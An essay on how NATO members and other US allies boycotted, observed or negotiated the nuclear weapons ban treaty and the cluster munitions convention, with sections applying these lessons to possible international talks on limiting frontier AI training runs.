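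Brende set out his reasons the day after the vote, in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* (2016). "Norway will not support proposals that would weaken NATO's role as a defence alliance," he said. He called a ban that came before disarmament "empty posturing", because nuclear-armed states would not take part, and feared it would undermine work in other forums. He also thought it wrong for NATO countries to begin disarming on their own while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea kept their weapons.

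Yet Norway largely agreed with the ban's supporters that the nuclear powers were at fault. Its disarmament envoy, Knut Langeland, told the committee that progress had been too slow because those powers had not engaged wholeheartedly, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Explanation of Vote on UN resolution on nuclear weapons* (2016). He also cited an April 2016 decision by the Norwegian parliament asking the government to work towards a legal framework for "balanced, mutual, irreversible and verifiable" elimination. The government took this to mean that the nuclear powers had to be included, so it could say that its no vote followed parliament's decision as well as showing loyalty to NATO.

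### The boycott and NATO's later statements

Talks on banning nuclear weapons opened in New York on 27 March 2017. Outside the General Assembly hall, the American, British and French ambassadors explained why they were not attending. Representatives of about 20 other countries stood with them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US and other nuclear-armed states boycott UN meeting to discuss banning nukes*. TRT World's *US among 40 countries to boycott UN nuclear weapons ban talks* (2017) reports that the South Korean and Albanian envoys also spoke, and that nearly 40 states were staying away.

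In UN (2017) footage of the three ambassadors, the American, Nikki Haley, asked whether anyone believed North Korea would agree to a ban. If others went ahead in good faith, she said, North Korea "would be the one cheering" while the people she represented would be at risk. Her British colleague, Matthew Rycroft, said the negotiations "cannot and will not work". Alexis Lamek of France feared that a ban would divide the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which five states may have nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them.

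Haley was right about North Korea, which had voted for the mandate but did not take part in the talks. No state with nuclear weapons did, according to a July 2017 American statement that Pacific Sentinel (2017) reposted. The US also noted there that no ally relying on American nuclear protection had supported the final text. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, had cast the only vote against it.

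On 20 September 2017, the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) opened for signature, NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, announced that its members could not support it. The council urged partner countries to think again, and NATO members rejected any argument that the treaty contributed to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states without their signature. Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about the TPNW* (2021) calls it rare and perhaps unprecedented for the council to comment on a treaty that was not yet in force and that its members did not support.

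The United States later went further. In October 2020, when the treaty was three ratifications short of the 50 it needed, Washington wrote to governments that had joined and urged them to leave, according to Common Dreams (2020). The treaty still took effect in January 2021. NATO's council had repeated its opposition in December 2020, and the alliance's leaders did so again at their June 2021 summit (Grant, 2021, *The NATO Brussels Communiqué*).

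Staying away from the talks thus became a joint position that every member had endorsed. This made it harder for any government to join later, because that government would be breaking with a common policy as well as disagreeing with Washington.

### Alliance unity as a deterrent

Deterrence works only if an adversary believes the alliance would use its weapons. If Russia were considering an attack on a NATO member and thought one or two allies would refuse overflights, close their ports or block a decision in Brussels, it might decide the risk was worth taking. An ally that ratified a ban would be announcing some of those refusals in advance.

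The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018), which Norway's parliament had requested, concluded that ratification by any ally would divide NATO, chiefly to the benefit of countries that threaten it. The ministry also cited NATO's 1979 decision on nuclear missiles in Europe. Governments with doubts recorded them in footnotes to later NATO declarations, and in the ministry's view they lost influence and weakened the alliance.

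The ban's supporters reply that NATO has always tolerated such differences. PAX points out that Iceland, Denmark and Norway restrict visits by nuclear-capable ships. Lennane and Wright (2021) add in an ICAN report, *Why NATO Members Should Join the UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons*, that many allies have joined treaties banning other weapons that some NATO members still use, without any fundamental harm to the alliance. NATO also survived the footnotes that allies added to its communiqués to record their dissent.

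None of this settles the matter, because no NATO member has joined the nuclear ban. The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, has joined. The European Leadership Network's *At cross purposes* (2026) notes that American forces operate there with missiles that could strike China in a war. So an ally can join the ban and still deepen its conventional military cooperation with Washington. But the Philippines is not part of NATO's nuclear planning, so its experience offers little evidence about the danger that one ally might block the others.

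The argument from unity is much stronger against joining a treaty than against attending talks, because a ratified ban would limit what an ally could do in a war and sending a delegation to New York would not. An adversary would also learn little from the delegation's presence, especially if the ally had said beforehand that it would not accept a ban.

### What NATO membership rules out

Norwegian officials claimed at the time that even taking part in the negotiations would breach Norway's obligations to NATO, according to News in English. The government's own review did not support this claim. It found that ratifying the ban would conflict with Norway's political obligations, meaning the strategy documents and summit declarations that NATO's leaders have adopted unanimously. It found no legal conflict with NATO's founding treaty, which does not mention nuclear weapons. The Dutch attended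 the negotiations and cited their NATO obligations as a reason to vote against the text, so they apparently did not think those obligations barred them from taking part.

Supporters of the ban make the same legal point but draw the opposite conclusion. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* argues that nuclear deterrence is merely a NATO policy, which the members can change. Changing it requires all the members to agree, so a single government that wants to join the ban must either persuade the others or contradict what it has already endorsed.

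The ban's text is a more serious obstacle. It prohibits members from threatening to use nuclear weapons, hosting them, or assisting or encouraging anyone to do what the treaty forbids. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks these rules by relying on an ally's nuclear weapons. A legal study, *Is the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Accessible to Umbrella States?*, concludes that such a state would breach a core provision by joining. Chatham House thinks that following a deterrence policy is probably too vague to count as a threat, but leaves open whether supporting the policy counts as encouragement.

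Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Clinic Reports Call on NATO Members* argues that a NATO member could usually join the nuclear weapons ban without breaking its alliance treaty. It could still fight alongside nuclear-armed states, provided that it did not help with prohibited acts, but it would have to stop relying on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defence. This seems the best reading of the ban's text, and it means that the slogans for and against joining are both misleading.

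The European Leadership Network expects that a NATO member would in practice have to leave the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, and that a host country would also have to return the American bombs to the United States. Norway hosts none in peacetime, so its main loss would be its seat in the group. The ministry argued that giving up that seat would be a poor way to promote disarmament.

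### A ban without the states that have the weapons

If only states that have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT join a ban, the number of warheads stays the same. "A ban treaty would not rid us of one nuclear weapon," Australia's ambassador told the First Committee. Langeland contrasted the ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries that possessed chemical weapons had helped to negotiate.

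In a harsher version of this argument, a ban would put pressure only on democracies. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament, but they have no comparable way to influence Moscow or Pyongyang. Chatham House reports frustration within NATO that groups promoting the ban seem to concentrate on Western democracies.

Austria's ambassador answered that no comparable treaty had begun with every state taking part. According to Reif (2016), in *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*, Mexico's ambassador called the ban a major step but not an end in itself. Supporters expected the ban to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable.

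ICAN also argued that Washington contradicted itself by dismissing a ban without the nuclear powers as meaningless while describing so many military consequences in the American paper. Beatrice Fihn, who then led ICAN, made a similar point in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *First round of U.N. talks on nuclear ban treaty, Part 1*, where she says the protest outside the hall showed how worried the opponents were about the treaty's "real impact".

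The two American claims can both be true, since a ban could leave every Russian warhead in place and still stop a NATO member from hosting American ones. The better objection to a ban is therefore that it changes things on one side only, not that it changes nothing. Most of that change would require umbrella states to join, so they could prevent it by refusing to sign, even if they had attended the talks.

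### Lending credit to a text one will reject

Each delegation makes a conference look more representative. Attending can also raise hopes at home that the government will sign, and a government that later refuses may seem to have acted in bad faith. Governments rarely made these arguments openly, but they may explain why Washington asked its allies to stay away as well as to vote no.

The argument for staying away was stronger than usual in this case because the 2016 mandate called for an instrument "to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination". An umbrella state could predict that it would reject any treaty that fulfilled this mandate, so its delegates could hardly claim to be negotiating towards the agreed aim.

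The talks only partly support the argument. The Dutch vote put a NATO member's objections on the record, and the alliance later gave much the same reasons in a statement. This probably hurt the treaty's standing. Switzerland, which belongs to no alliance, also took part. It voted for the text but decided in 2018 not to sign, so its vote lent support to a treaty it would not accept. The risk therefore seems to come mainly from what a government does at the end of the talks, which it can still control after deciding to attend.

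The boycott did not stop the treaty, because the conference followed the General Assembly's rules and could adopt a text by vote without the absent governments' consent.

### Harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Opponents also feared that a ban would weaken the NPT by giving governments a rival forum. A state could take credit for joining the ban while paying less attention to the older treaty and its inspections. The ban requires its members to accept basic inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but does not require all of them to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of rules. According to Norway's review, the basic rules failed to prevent Iraq from diverting civilian nuclear material and facilities to weapons work in the early 1990s.

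The wording of one article added to the suspicion, because it protects members' obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics took this to mean that the ban would override the NPT. Chatham House reports that many people involved in the negotiations had intended the reverse, and that the wording was one reason Singapore abstained on the final text.

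The ban's supporters have the better legal case. Lennane and Wright point out that a state that left the NPT for the ban would gain no freedom to build a weapon. Norway's own review likewise found that the ban did not contradict the NPT, and that its inspection rules were in line with the older treaty and reinforced it. Under the ban, states that already apply the Additional Protocol must continue to do so. Several governments tried during the talks to make the protocol compulsory, but failed. Norway also wanted that rule but did not take part in the talks.

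The remaining worry about a rival forum is political, and the objectors themselves could cause some of the harm. Hall reports that France, Britain and the United States told the First Committee that a ban would make consensus at the next NPT review conference impossible. Consensus would require the consent of those three governments, so their prediction could also serve as a threat.

### How far the case carries over to frontier AI

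No protector has promised to defend an ally with frontier AI the way the United States has with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would therefore not contradict a defence guarantee the way the nuclear ban did, so Norway's main reason for staying out of the ban would not apply.

Many allied states rely on American chips, cloud services, AI models and intelligence. This strengthens the case for caution because Washington could withdraw such help a little at a time. Delaying a chip export licence, or giving one ally's agencies later access to a new model than others get, would be a much smaller step than ending a nuclear guarantee, which would alarm every other ally. It would also be easier to reverse or deny. An allied government might therefore find such a threat more believable than a threat to end its defence treaty. But using this leverage would also hurt the United States, because American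 companies earn money from allied customers, who would have a reason to look for other suppliers if access depended on how they voted at the UN.

The military reasons in the 2016 paper would apply best to a treaty on how governments use AI. If a treaty banned members from assisting anyone who used a certain kind of model to choose targets, and American forces used one in a joint headquarters, allied officers there would face much the same problem as officers involved in nuclear planning. An interoperability clause might solve it. A treaty that required developers to test new models before release would barely affect joint operations, so an ally could not use the military argument against it.

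The objection that a treaty means little without the leading states is at least as strong for frontier AI, because inspectors could not enter an American or Chinese developer's premises without its government's consent. But allies would have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. American AI companies sell to allied customers and use chips made with Dutch machines. Allied governments could attach conditions to that trade, but if China stayed outside the treaty, American companies would bear most of the burden, and Haley's complaint about North Korea would apply to China.

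Whether an ally could reasonably refuse even to attend would depend on the mandate for the talks. If the mandate called for a halt to frontier development, an ally that opposed a halt could say in advance that it would reject the result, as umbrella states could in 2016. If the mandate were to negotiate rules on testing or reporting accidents, the content of the agreement would be much less settled, and a government that stayed away could not plausibly claim to know that the text would be unacceptable. To avoid appearing simply to follow Washington, it would need reasons of its own, such as those Britain gave for not signing the Paris statement in 2025.

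The fear of harming an existing treaty hardly applies to AI yet. Norway was defending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and decades of inspections behind it, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention has not even entered into force. Washington could argue instead that UN talks would disrupt its AI dialogue with China. Allies might accept that argument if the dialogue were producing real limits, even though they have no part in it.

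## The case for attending only the early stages or observing

Most of the governments that boycotted the nuclear ban talks in 2017 had discussed the same subject in Geneva the year before. The working group there could only make recommendations, so these governments could argue their case without having to accept or reject a treaty. An allied state can also return as an observer after others have concluded the treaty. Either way, it hopes to stay informed, and perhaps to have a little influence, without doing anything its security partner would seriously mind.

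### The Geneva working group of 2016

The General Assembly set up the working group in 2015 and allowed it up to 15 working days to discuss how to advance nuclear disarmament. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. In *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*, Rauf counts 24 of NATO's 28 members among the participants, along with Australia, Japan and South Korea.

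These umbrella states proposed their own plan, which they called the "progressive" approach. Governments would work on several "building blocks" at once, such as bringing the treaty banning nuclear tests into force and negotiating cuts below the limits in the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia. Once arsenals had shrunk to a "minimization point", the last stage before zero, states would negotiate a convention to abolish the rest. But those negotiations could begin only when all states considered a world without nuclear weapons achievable, so any nuclear power could postpone them indefinitely.

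Most of the other participants wanted a short ban treaty that could start without the nuclear powers. The umbrella states answered that the NPT left no legal gap, and that the nuclear powers would stay out of any process that ignored their security.

The chair, Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, circulated three versions of his report between 28 July and 18 August. The draft noted that a majority of states supported opening negotiations in 2017. On the last day, 19 August, many delegations expected to adopt the report by consensus, but Australia said it could not support the text and called for a vote. Guatemala responded with an oral amendment that made the group itself recommend negotiations, and the majority accepted it. The amended report passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

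An Australian spokesman described the vote as "the most effective way to register our opposition" (Reif, 2016, *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations*). It was a poor way to do so, because the group did not record how each state voted, and Australia ended up with a stronger text than the one it had objected to.

The umbrella states' presence probably softened the draft for a while. Reif reports that the most disputed paragraphs went through several revisions meant to reconcile the two sides, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had wanted a ban. The final report also described the umbrella states' alternative. But there is no sign that they slowed the process. The group finished on schedule, and the First Committee approved the mandate for negotiations ten weeks later.

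The vote also suggests that allies have more freedom early on. At least 27 umbrella states had taken part in the group, but only 22 states voted no, so at least five umbrella states abstained, missed the vote or voted yes. In October, after Washington had sent its paper to NATO, every umbrella state in the alliance except the Netherlands voted no. The comparison is rough because some delegations may have left Geneva before the group's last vote.

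### Japan's speech in March 2017

Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, and it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. It voted against the mandate in October 2016, but the next day its foreign minister, Fumio Kishida, who represented a Hiroshima constituency, said he believed Japan should take part in the talks.

When talks on a nuclear weapons ban opened on 27 March 2017, the American, British and French ambassadors protested outside the hall. Japan's disarmament ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, went in and told the conference that Japan would find it difficult to take part constructively and in good faith. He argued that a ban made without the nuclear powers would deepen the division between them and other states, and also divide the states without nuclear weapons. Japan then withdrew from the negotiations, and Kishida defended the decision in Tokyo on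 similar grounds.

This reason does not explain the timing. Reif reports that by December 2016 the United States, Britain, France and Russia had said they would not participate, so Japan learned little about their intentions in March. Since Kishida first spoke, a new American president had taken office, and three weeks before the conference North Korea had fired missiles into the sea off Japan. Either event could have made the Japanese government less willing to differ from Washington, but its vote and speech do not show how much either mattered.

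Survivors of the atomic bombings who were at the conference reacted at once. Toshiki Fujimori, of the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo, told delegates on the opening day that he was heartbroken by his government's opposition to the talks. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, said Japan's speech had deepened survivors' feeling that their country had betrayed and abandoned them. That August, Nagasaki's mayor, Tomihisa Taue, said people in the bombed cities could not understand why Japan had refused even to negotiate.

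Japan's brief appearance let it put its reasons on the conference record and avoid standing with the protesters outside. But Japan left before it could learn anything from the negotiations or influence the text, and it was still blamed at home for staying out. A government that attends only to announce its departure gets very few of the benefits of early attendance.

### Who observed the ban treaty's meetings

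States that have not joined the ban treaty can attend its meetings as observers. They can speak and submit papers, and they pay a share of the costs. The attendance figures for the first three meetings come from the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022), its *Report of the second Meeting of States Parties* (2023) and its *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025), which is dated the last day of that meeting.

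| Meeting | Observer states | NATO members observing | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, June 2022 | 34 | Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway | Observed |
| New York, November–December 2023 | 35 | Belgium, Germany, Norway | Observed |
| New York, March 2025 | 31 | None | Observed |
| New York, November–December 2026 (review conference) | 46 | Norway absent at the opening; others unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

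Finland and Sweden also observed in 2022, when both were applying to join NATO, but neither returned in 2023. Japan and South Korea are on none of the first three lists.

The NATO observers spent much of their speaking time explaining why they would not join the nuclear ban treaty. Norway's envoy said in the country's *Observer statement* (2022) that attending was "not a step towards signing nor ratifying" the treaty, and that joining would be incompatible with Norway's NATO obligations. He wanted dialogue that would "counter polarisation", but also said that Norway stood fully behind NATO's nuclear posture. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Germany and Norway both restated NATO's policy at that meeting.

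The Netherlands observed the first meeting of states parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2022, but criticized the treaty. *Statement by the Netherlands at the 1st Meeting of States Parties* (2022) says that the lack of provisions for verifying disarmament harms the treaty's credibility, and that its relationship to the NPT remains unclear. The Netherlands still said that it appreciated the chance to observe and that open dialogue was essential. Its foreign ministry later concluded that continuing to observe "is not useful", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW2MSP*, and the Netherlands did not attend in 2023.

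By then the remaining observers were speaking more strongly in favor of nuclear deterrence. Norway's statement to the 2023 meeting, *TPNW*, repeats much of the 2022 text but adds explicit support for NATO's nuclear sharing, under which some allies host American bombs and train to deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some analysts thought this might be the first time Norway had endorsed those deployments in a multilateral disarmament forum. Germany, which like Belgium takes part in nuclear sharing, told the meeting that Russian aggression had made deterrence more important to many states, including Germany.

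No NATO member appears on the 2025 list. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that the Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, later told parliament that Norway was absent because of heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO. The threats are only part of the explanation, since Norway had attended in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

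Unity explains the change better. The Dutch had already left, and Finland and Sweden had stopped attending around the time they joined the alliance, so a NATO state observing in 2025 would have been one of few. Donald Trump had also returned to office that January, and many European governments were unsure of his commitment to NATO. That could have made them more careful, though Eide's explanation, as Teige reports it, does not mention Washington.

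Australia also depends on American nuclear weapons but kept attending. It first attended as an observer in June 2022, a month after a Labor government took office. It may have been able to continue when the Europeans stopped because it had no common NATO position to break. If so, an ally with only a bilateral defence treaty may find it easier to observe than a member of an alliance that has taken a joint position.

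### The 2026 review conference

Five days before the review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, Norway's government had still not decided whether to attend. Teige reports that campaigners in the hall saw no Norwegian delegation at the opening. In October, Eide had defended the value of being present where governments discuss disarmament and said that the 2025 decision did not settle whether Norway would attend later meetings.

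Japan had announced on 24 November that it would not observe the nuclear ban treaty's review conference (*Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that the world could not give up nuclear weapons unless nuclear-armed states were involved (*Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*, News On Japan). Takamizawa had made much the same argument in 2017. Japan's absence angered a survivor of the atomic bombings (*A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks*, 2026).

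All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, puts attendance at 75 treaty members, 26 signatories and 46 observers, but does not name the observers. The members agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, and postponed setting up a trust fund for victims.

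They also warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. As an observer, Japan could have commented on that text without accepting the rest of the treaty.

### What observers gain and what they risk

Observing commits a state to little. Norway and the Netherlands both ruled out joining in their statements, and an observer can stop attending without breaking any promise to the treaty's members.

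The information gained by attending is worth less than it may seem. The UN publishes the reports and declarations, and 122 non-governmental organisations attended in 2023, so a government could follow most of the proceedings from home. A delegate mainly learns what the documents leave out, such as which members might compromise and which would rather lose a vote.

Observing also brings contact with the treaty's supporters, but Norway already had plenty. In its 2023 statement, Norway said it was chairing a conference on the nuclear test ban with Panama and had worked with Austria and Mexico on making disarmament irreversible. Panama, Austria and Mexico all belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A government with fewer diplomatic projects would gain more from observing.

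The most important benefit is probably credit with voters at home. In a 2021 debate in the Nordic Council, a forum for Nordic parliamentarians, a Norwegian Labour member said their party had campaigned for a world free of nuclear weapons. The member doubted that the treaty could achieve this unless the nuclear-armed states also committed to disarm, but noted that Norway was the first NATO country to decide to observe. Observing gave the government something to show voters without changing its defence policy. The credit does not last if the government later stops attending. In 2026 the head of the Norwegian campaign against nuclear weapons called the country's absence embarrassing.

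Critics of observing say that it annoys both sides. In the same Nordic Council debate, another Norwegian member, Helge André Njåstad, questioned NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, about Norway going to the meeting while Denmark and the rest of NATO stayed away. He asked Stoltenberg to answer as secretary-general, not as a Norwegian or a former prime minister. An ally that observes can expect such questions even if nobody threatens it.

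The treaty's members have complaints too. In their 2022 declaration, they welcomed the observers but criticised nuclear-armed states and "their allies under the nuclear umbrella" for taking no serious steps to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some members later feared outsiders might pay into a victims' trust fund to escape pressure to join. Members kept inviting observers despite these complaints.

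Observers' lack of a vote matters more. In 2023 the members argued over how strongly to condemn states that host another country's nuclear weapons. Russia had begun deploying its weapons in Belarus, but Germany and Belgium, which attended as observers, hosted American ones. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that works on UN affairs, Austria, Ireland and other Western members tried to keep the treaty open to democracies that rely on nuclear allies. The final text named no country, but it said that members were "disturbed by any placement" of nuclear weapons in non-nuclear states and urged all hosts to end the practice. Germany and Belgium may have benefited from having friends among the members, but they had no vote on a text that urged them to stop hosting American weapons.

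Finally, observing is easy to give up under pressure because it involves little commitment. The number of NATO members attending fell from four in 2022 to three and then to none. A protector that dislikes its allies attending doesn't need to threaten their defence guarantee, since a few objections may be enough to persuade them that the modest benefit isn't worth the trouble. The treaty's supporters therefore have little reason to make concessions to observers, who may not be there the next year.

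### An invitation to talks on frontier training runs

Suppose the General Assembly invites governments to a year of expert talks on whether to limit the largest training runs, the computations used to build frontier models. The United States stays away, as it did from the June 2026 exchanges on military AI. One of its allies has no frontier developer but hosts data centres owned by American companies and has a small public institute that tests AI models. The ally's government must decide whether to send anyone.

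An ally that attended would learn what other governments mean by a limit. Some might want to cap the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure to identify models that need closer scrutiny, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Others might prefer to restrict models that show dangerous abilities in tests, however much computation went into them. The ally would also hear whether inspectors would count chips, measure electricity use or rely on companies' reports. Each choice would affect its data centres differently, and it could object before other governments had committed to a draft.

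Attending would also have drawbacks for the ally. If its experts argued against inspections of foreign-owned data centres, the other participants would learn where it was vulnerable. Its institute might have tested American models under confidentiality agreements, so its staff would have to explain the methods without revealing the results. Other delegations might assume that it was reporting back to Washington and hold their frankest discussions elsewhere. The organisers could cite its presence as evidence that American allies took the idea seriously.

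An ally with a good testing institute has a reason to attend the early stages of AI talks, because it could have more influence there than the umbrella states had in the nuclear working group in Geneva. Diplomats could draft a ban on nuclear weapons without knowing how to build the weapons, but they would need technical advice to write a workable limit on training runs, and few governments can provide it. The ally would also have more to lose than the umbrella states did if its experts spoke carelessly.

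The ally's first real decision might come when the chair presents a final report. If the group can vote, the ally should be wary of opposing a mild text that others are ready to accept, because the majority may replace it with a stronger one, as Australia's experience shows. If the group works by consensus, the ally could block the report alone, but everyone would know it had done so.

The ally's larger decision comes before the mandate vote, while it can still press for talks on limits and reporting instead of a halt. It should decide which wording it could accept and tell the sponsors while they are still collecting votes. It should also tell Washington, which will be less alarmed if it hears this from the ally before the roll call. If the ally waits until the opening day of the talks, as Japan did, it can no longer change the mandate, and its public may see a refusal then as a broken promise.

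## The case for negotiating in order to shape the text

An ally that takes part in treaty negotiations can offer its signature in exchange for changes to the text. This may also help the protector, because the ally can defend its interests in talks it refuses to attend. American allies have tried this with very different results. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to negotiate the nuclear ban in 2017, got almost nothing it asked for. In 2008, a larger group of allies negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions and won an interoperability clause, Article 21.

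### Why the Netherlands went to New York

The Dutch government went to the talks under strong pressure from parliament. The Dutch Red Cross, the ASN bank and the peace organisation PAX had gathered 45,608 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons, and campaigner Krista van Velzen spoke for the signatories in parliament. On 28 April, the day of the debate, Servaes (2016) tabled a motion, *Motie van het lid Servaes c.s*, noting that parliament had already asked the government to take part in international talks on a ban. On 17 May a large majority told the government to work actively to start negotiations, according to PAX's *The Netherlands should actively negotiate an international nuclear weapons ban treaty*.

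In October 2016, the Dutch government abstained in the UN vote on the mandate, although parliament wanted it to vote in favour and Washington pressed it to vote against, according to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016).

The Dutch government's explanation of its vote, *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016), set three conditions for a ban on nuclear weapons. The ban should be comprehensive and verifiable, must not detract from the NPT, and should have the support of states with and without nuclear weapons. The government also promised to ensure that any ban would be fully compatible with its NATO obligations.

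### What the Dutch asked for

At the start of the second round of talks, in June 2017, the Dutch delegation repeated its conditions on NATO, verification and the NPT. It no longer listed support from the nuclear powers as a condition.

The main obstacle was the list of prohibitions in Article 1. Dall (2017) notes that its ban on stationing is directed at NATO members that host American bombs, such as the Netherlands. The Dutch proposed a "temporality clause" to reconcile the prohibitions with their commitments to NATO. The name suggests that some prohibitions would have applied only after a delay, so that the Netherlands could join while the alliance still relied on nuclear weapons. The Dutch government said afterwards that most delegations could not reconcile the clause with their views on a ban.

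The Dutch did little better on the NPT. According to *Banning the Bomb* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), a running account of the talks, they suggested that the new treaty require its members to adhere to the older one. The next draft instead dropped its reference to rights and obligations under the NPT. The Dutch came closest to winning a concession, though one that changed very little, when they objected to an article on further disarmament measures. They feared it would create a rival to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva. The third draft removed the article but moved its core, the power to adopt additional protocols, to another part of the text.

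Meanwhile the text became harder for a NATO member to accept. The third draft, released on 3 July, added a ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also required states that joined to declare any foreign nuclear weapons on their soil and have them removed, as Austria had wanted.

On 7 July the conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, proposed adopting the treaty by consensus, to long applause. The Netherlands called for a vote and lost it 122 to 1, with Singapore abstaining. Without that vote, the treaty might have passed with no recorded opposition.

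In 2022 the Dutch government told members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons that its suggestions in the 2017 negotiations could have made the treaty more acceptable to other NATO allies too. None of those allies had taken part in the negotiations. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the Dutch foreign ministry said in October 2023 that the Netherlands still could not join the treaty "in its current form".

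### How Article 21 entered the cluster munitions treaty

A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that scatters explosive bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and endanger civilians long after the fighting ends. Talks in the CCW had made little progress, so in November 2006 Norway, a NATO member, announced a separate conference. A core group of seven states ran the resulting Oslo Process: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. The United States did not take part even as an observer, according to The Monitor's *United States*.

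*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) describes a loose group of "like-minded" states, mostly American military allies, that formed during 2007. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were especially active. They wanted to keep some of their own weapons out of the ban, and they expected that refusing the treaty would be politically difficult. They also worried about how it would affect joint operations with allies that stayed outside, and Washington encouraged that worry.

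The difficulty came from the draft's ban on assistance, which obliged members never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbade. If American aircraft dropped cluster bombs during a joint campaign, an allied officer who had helped plan the mission, or an allied crew that had refuelled the aircraft, might have broken the treaty and perhaps a criminal law at home.

Washington raised this problem with its allies for months. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2008) quotes an American official saying that the United States had "spoken with" more than 110 countries about the treaty. In April 2008 Richard Kidd of the State Department said publicly that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counts 57 leaked American cables, from 24 locations, that deal with US concerns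 about the process. These contacts show that Washington wanted its allies to act, but many also had their own legal reasons to want a clause.

The allies first tried to change the draft at a conference in Wellington in February 2008. Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain pushed hard to get their proposals into the text. The chair, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate wording before the final conference in Dublin. The United Nations history of the treaty records that the draft did not change at Wellington and that the proposed amendments were put in a separate compendium. Several allies complained about the process but accepted the declaration that admitted them to the final talks.

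The Dublin conference opened on 19 May. *US pressure felt at Dublin cluster munitions conference* (Docherty 2008) reports that campaigners called the United States "the elephant not in the room". Two days into the talks, the American official Stephen Mull told journalists that the draft would stop US warships from taking part in disaster relief, because most American units carried cluster munitions. Borrie thinks this exaggeration made Mull hard to take seriously. Most delegates already knew they would need some solution for joint operations.

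The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, asked the Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener, to find one. She kept the discussions to fewer than 20 delegations. By the end of the first week, negotiators had generally agreed to leave the ban on assistance alone and put the exception in a new article. Her draft would also have let members "host" non-members that engaged in prohibited activities. Britain wanted those words because it was legally responsible for bases on its territory that the United States controlled in practice, and American forces probably stored cluster munitions there.

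The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows how delegations divided on 26 May over a draft provision on joint operations. Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands wanted such a provision, though several asked for clearer wording. Argentina, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela objected to the idea or to the draft. Zambia, speaking for the African group, disliked the concept but treated it as part of a compromise. Austria, which later helped lead the nuclear ban, said it had always understood why some states needed the provision.

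Britain gave up the hosting clause the next evening. On 28 May, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those its forces still used. O'Ceallaigh had circulated a complete text that morning. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign network, asked for stricter wording on assistance, but Canada refused any more changes. The 107 participating governments adopted the treaty on 30 May.

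### What Article 21 permits

*Interoperability and National Legislation*, a 2012 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the article's four paragraphs. The first two require members to encourage other states to join the treaty, tell their military partners about their obligations and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third lets members and their personnel engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids. Under the fourth, a member still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

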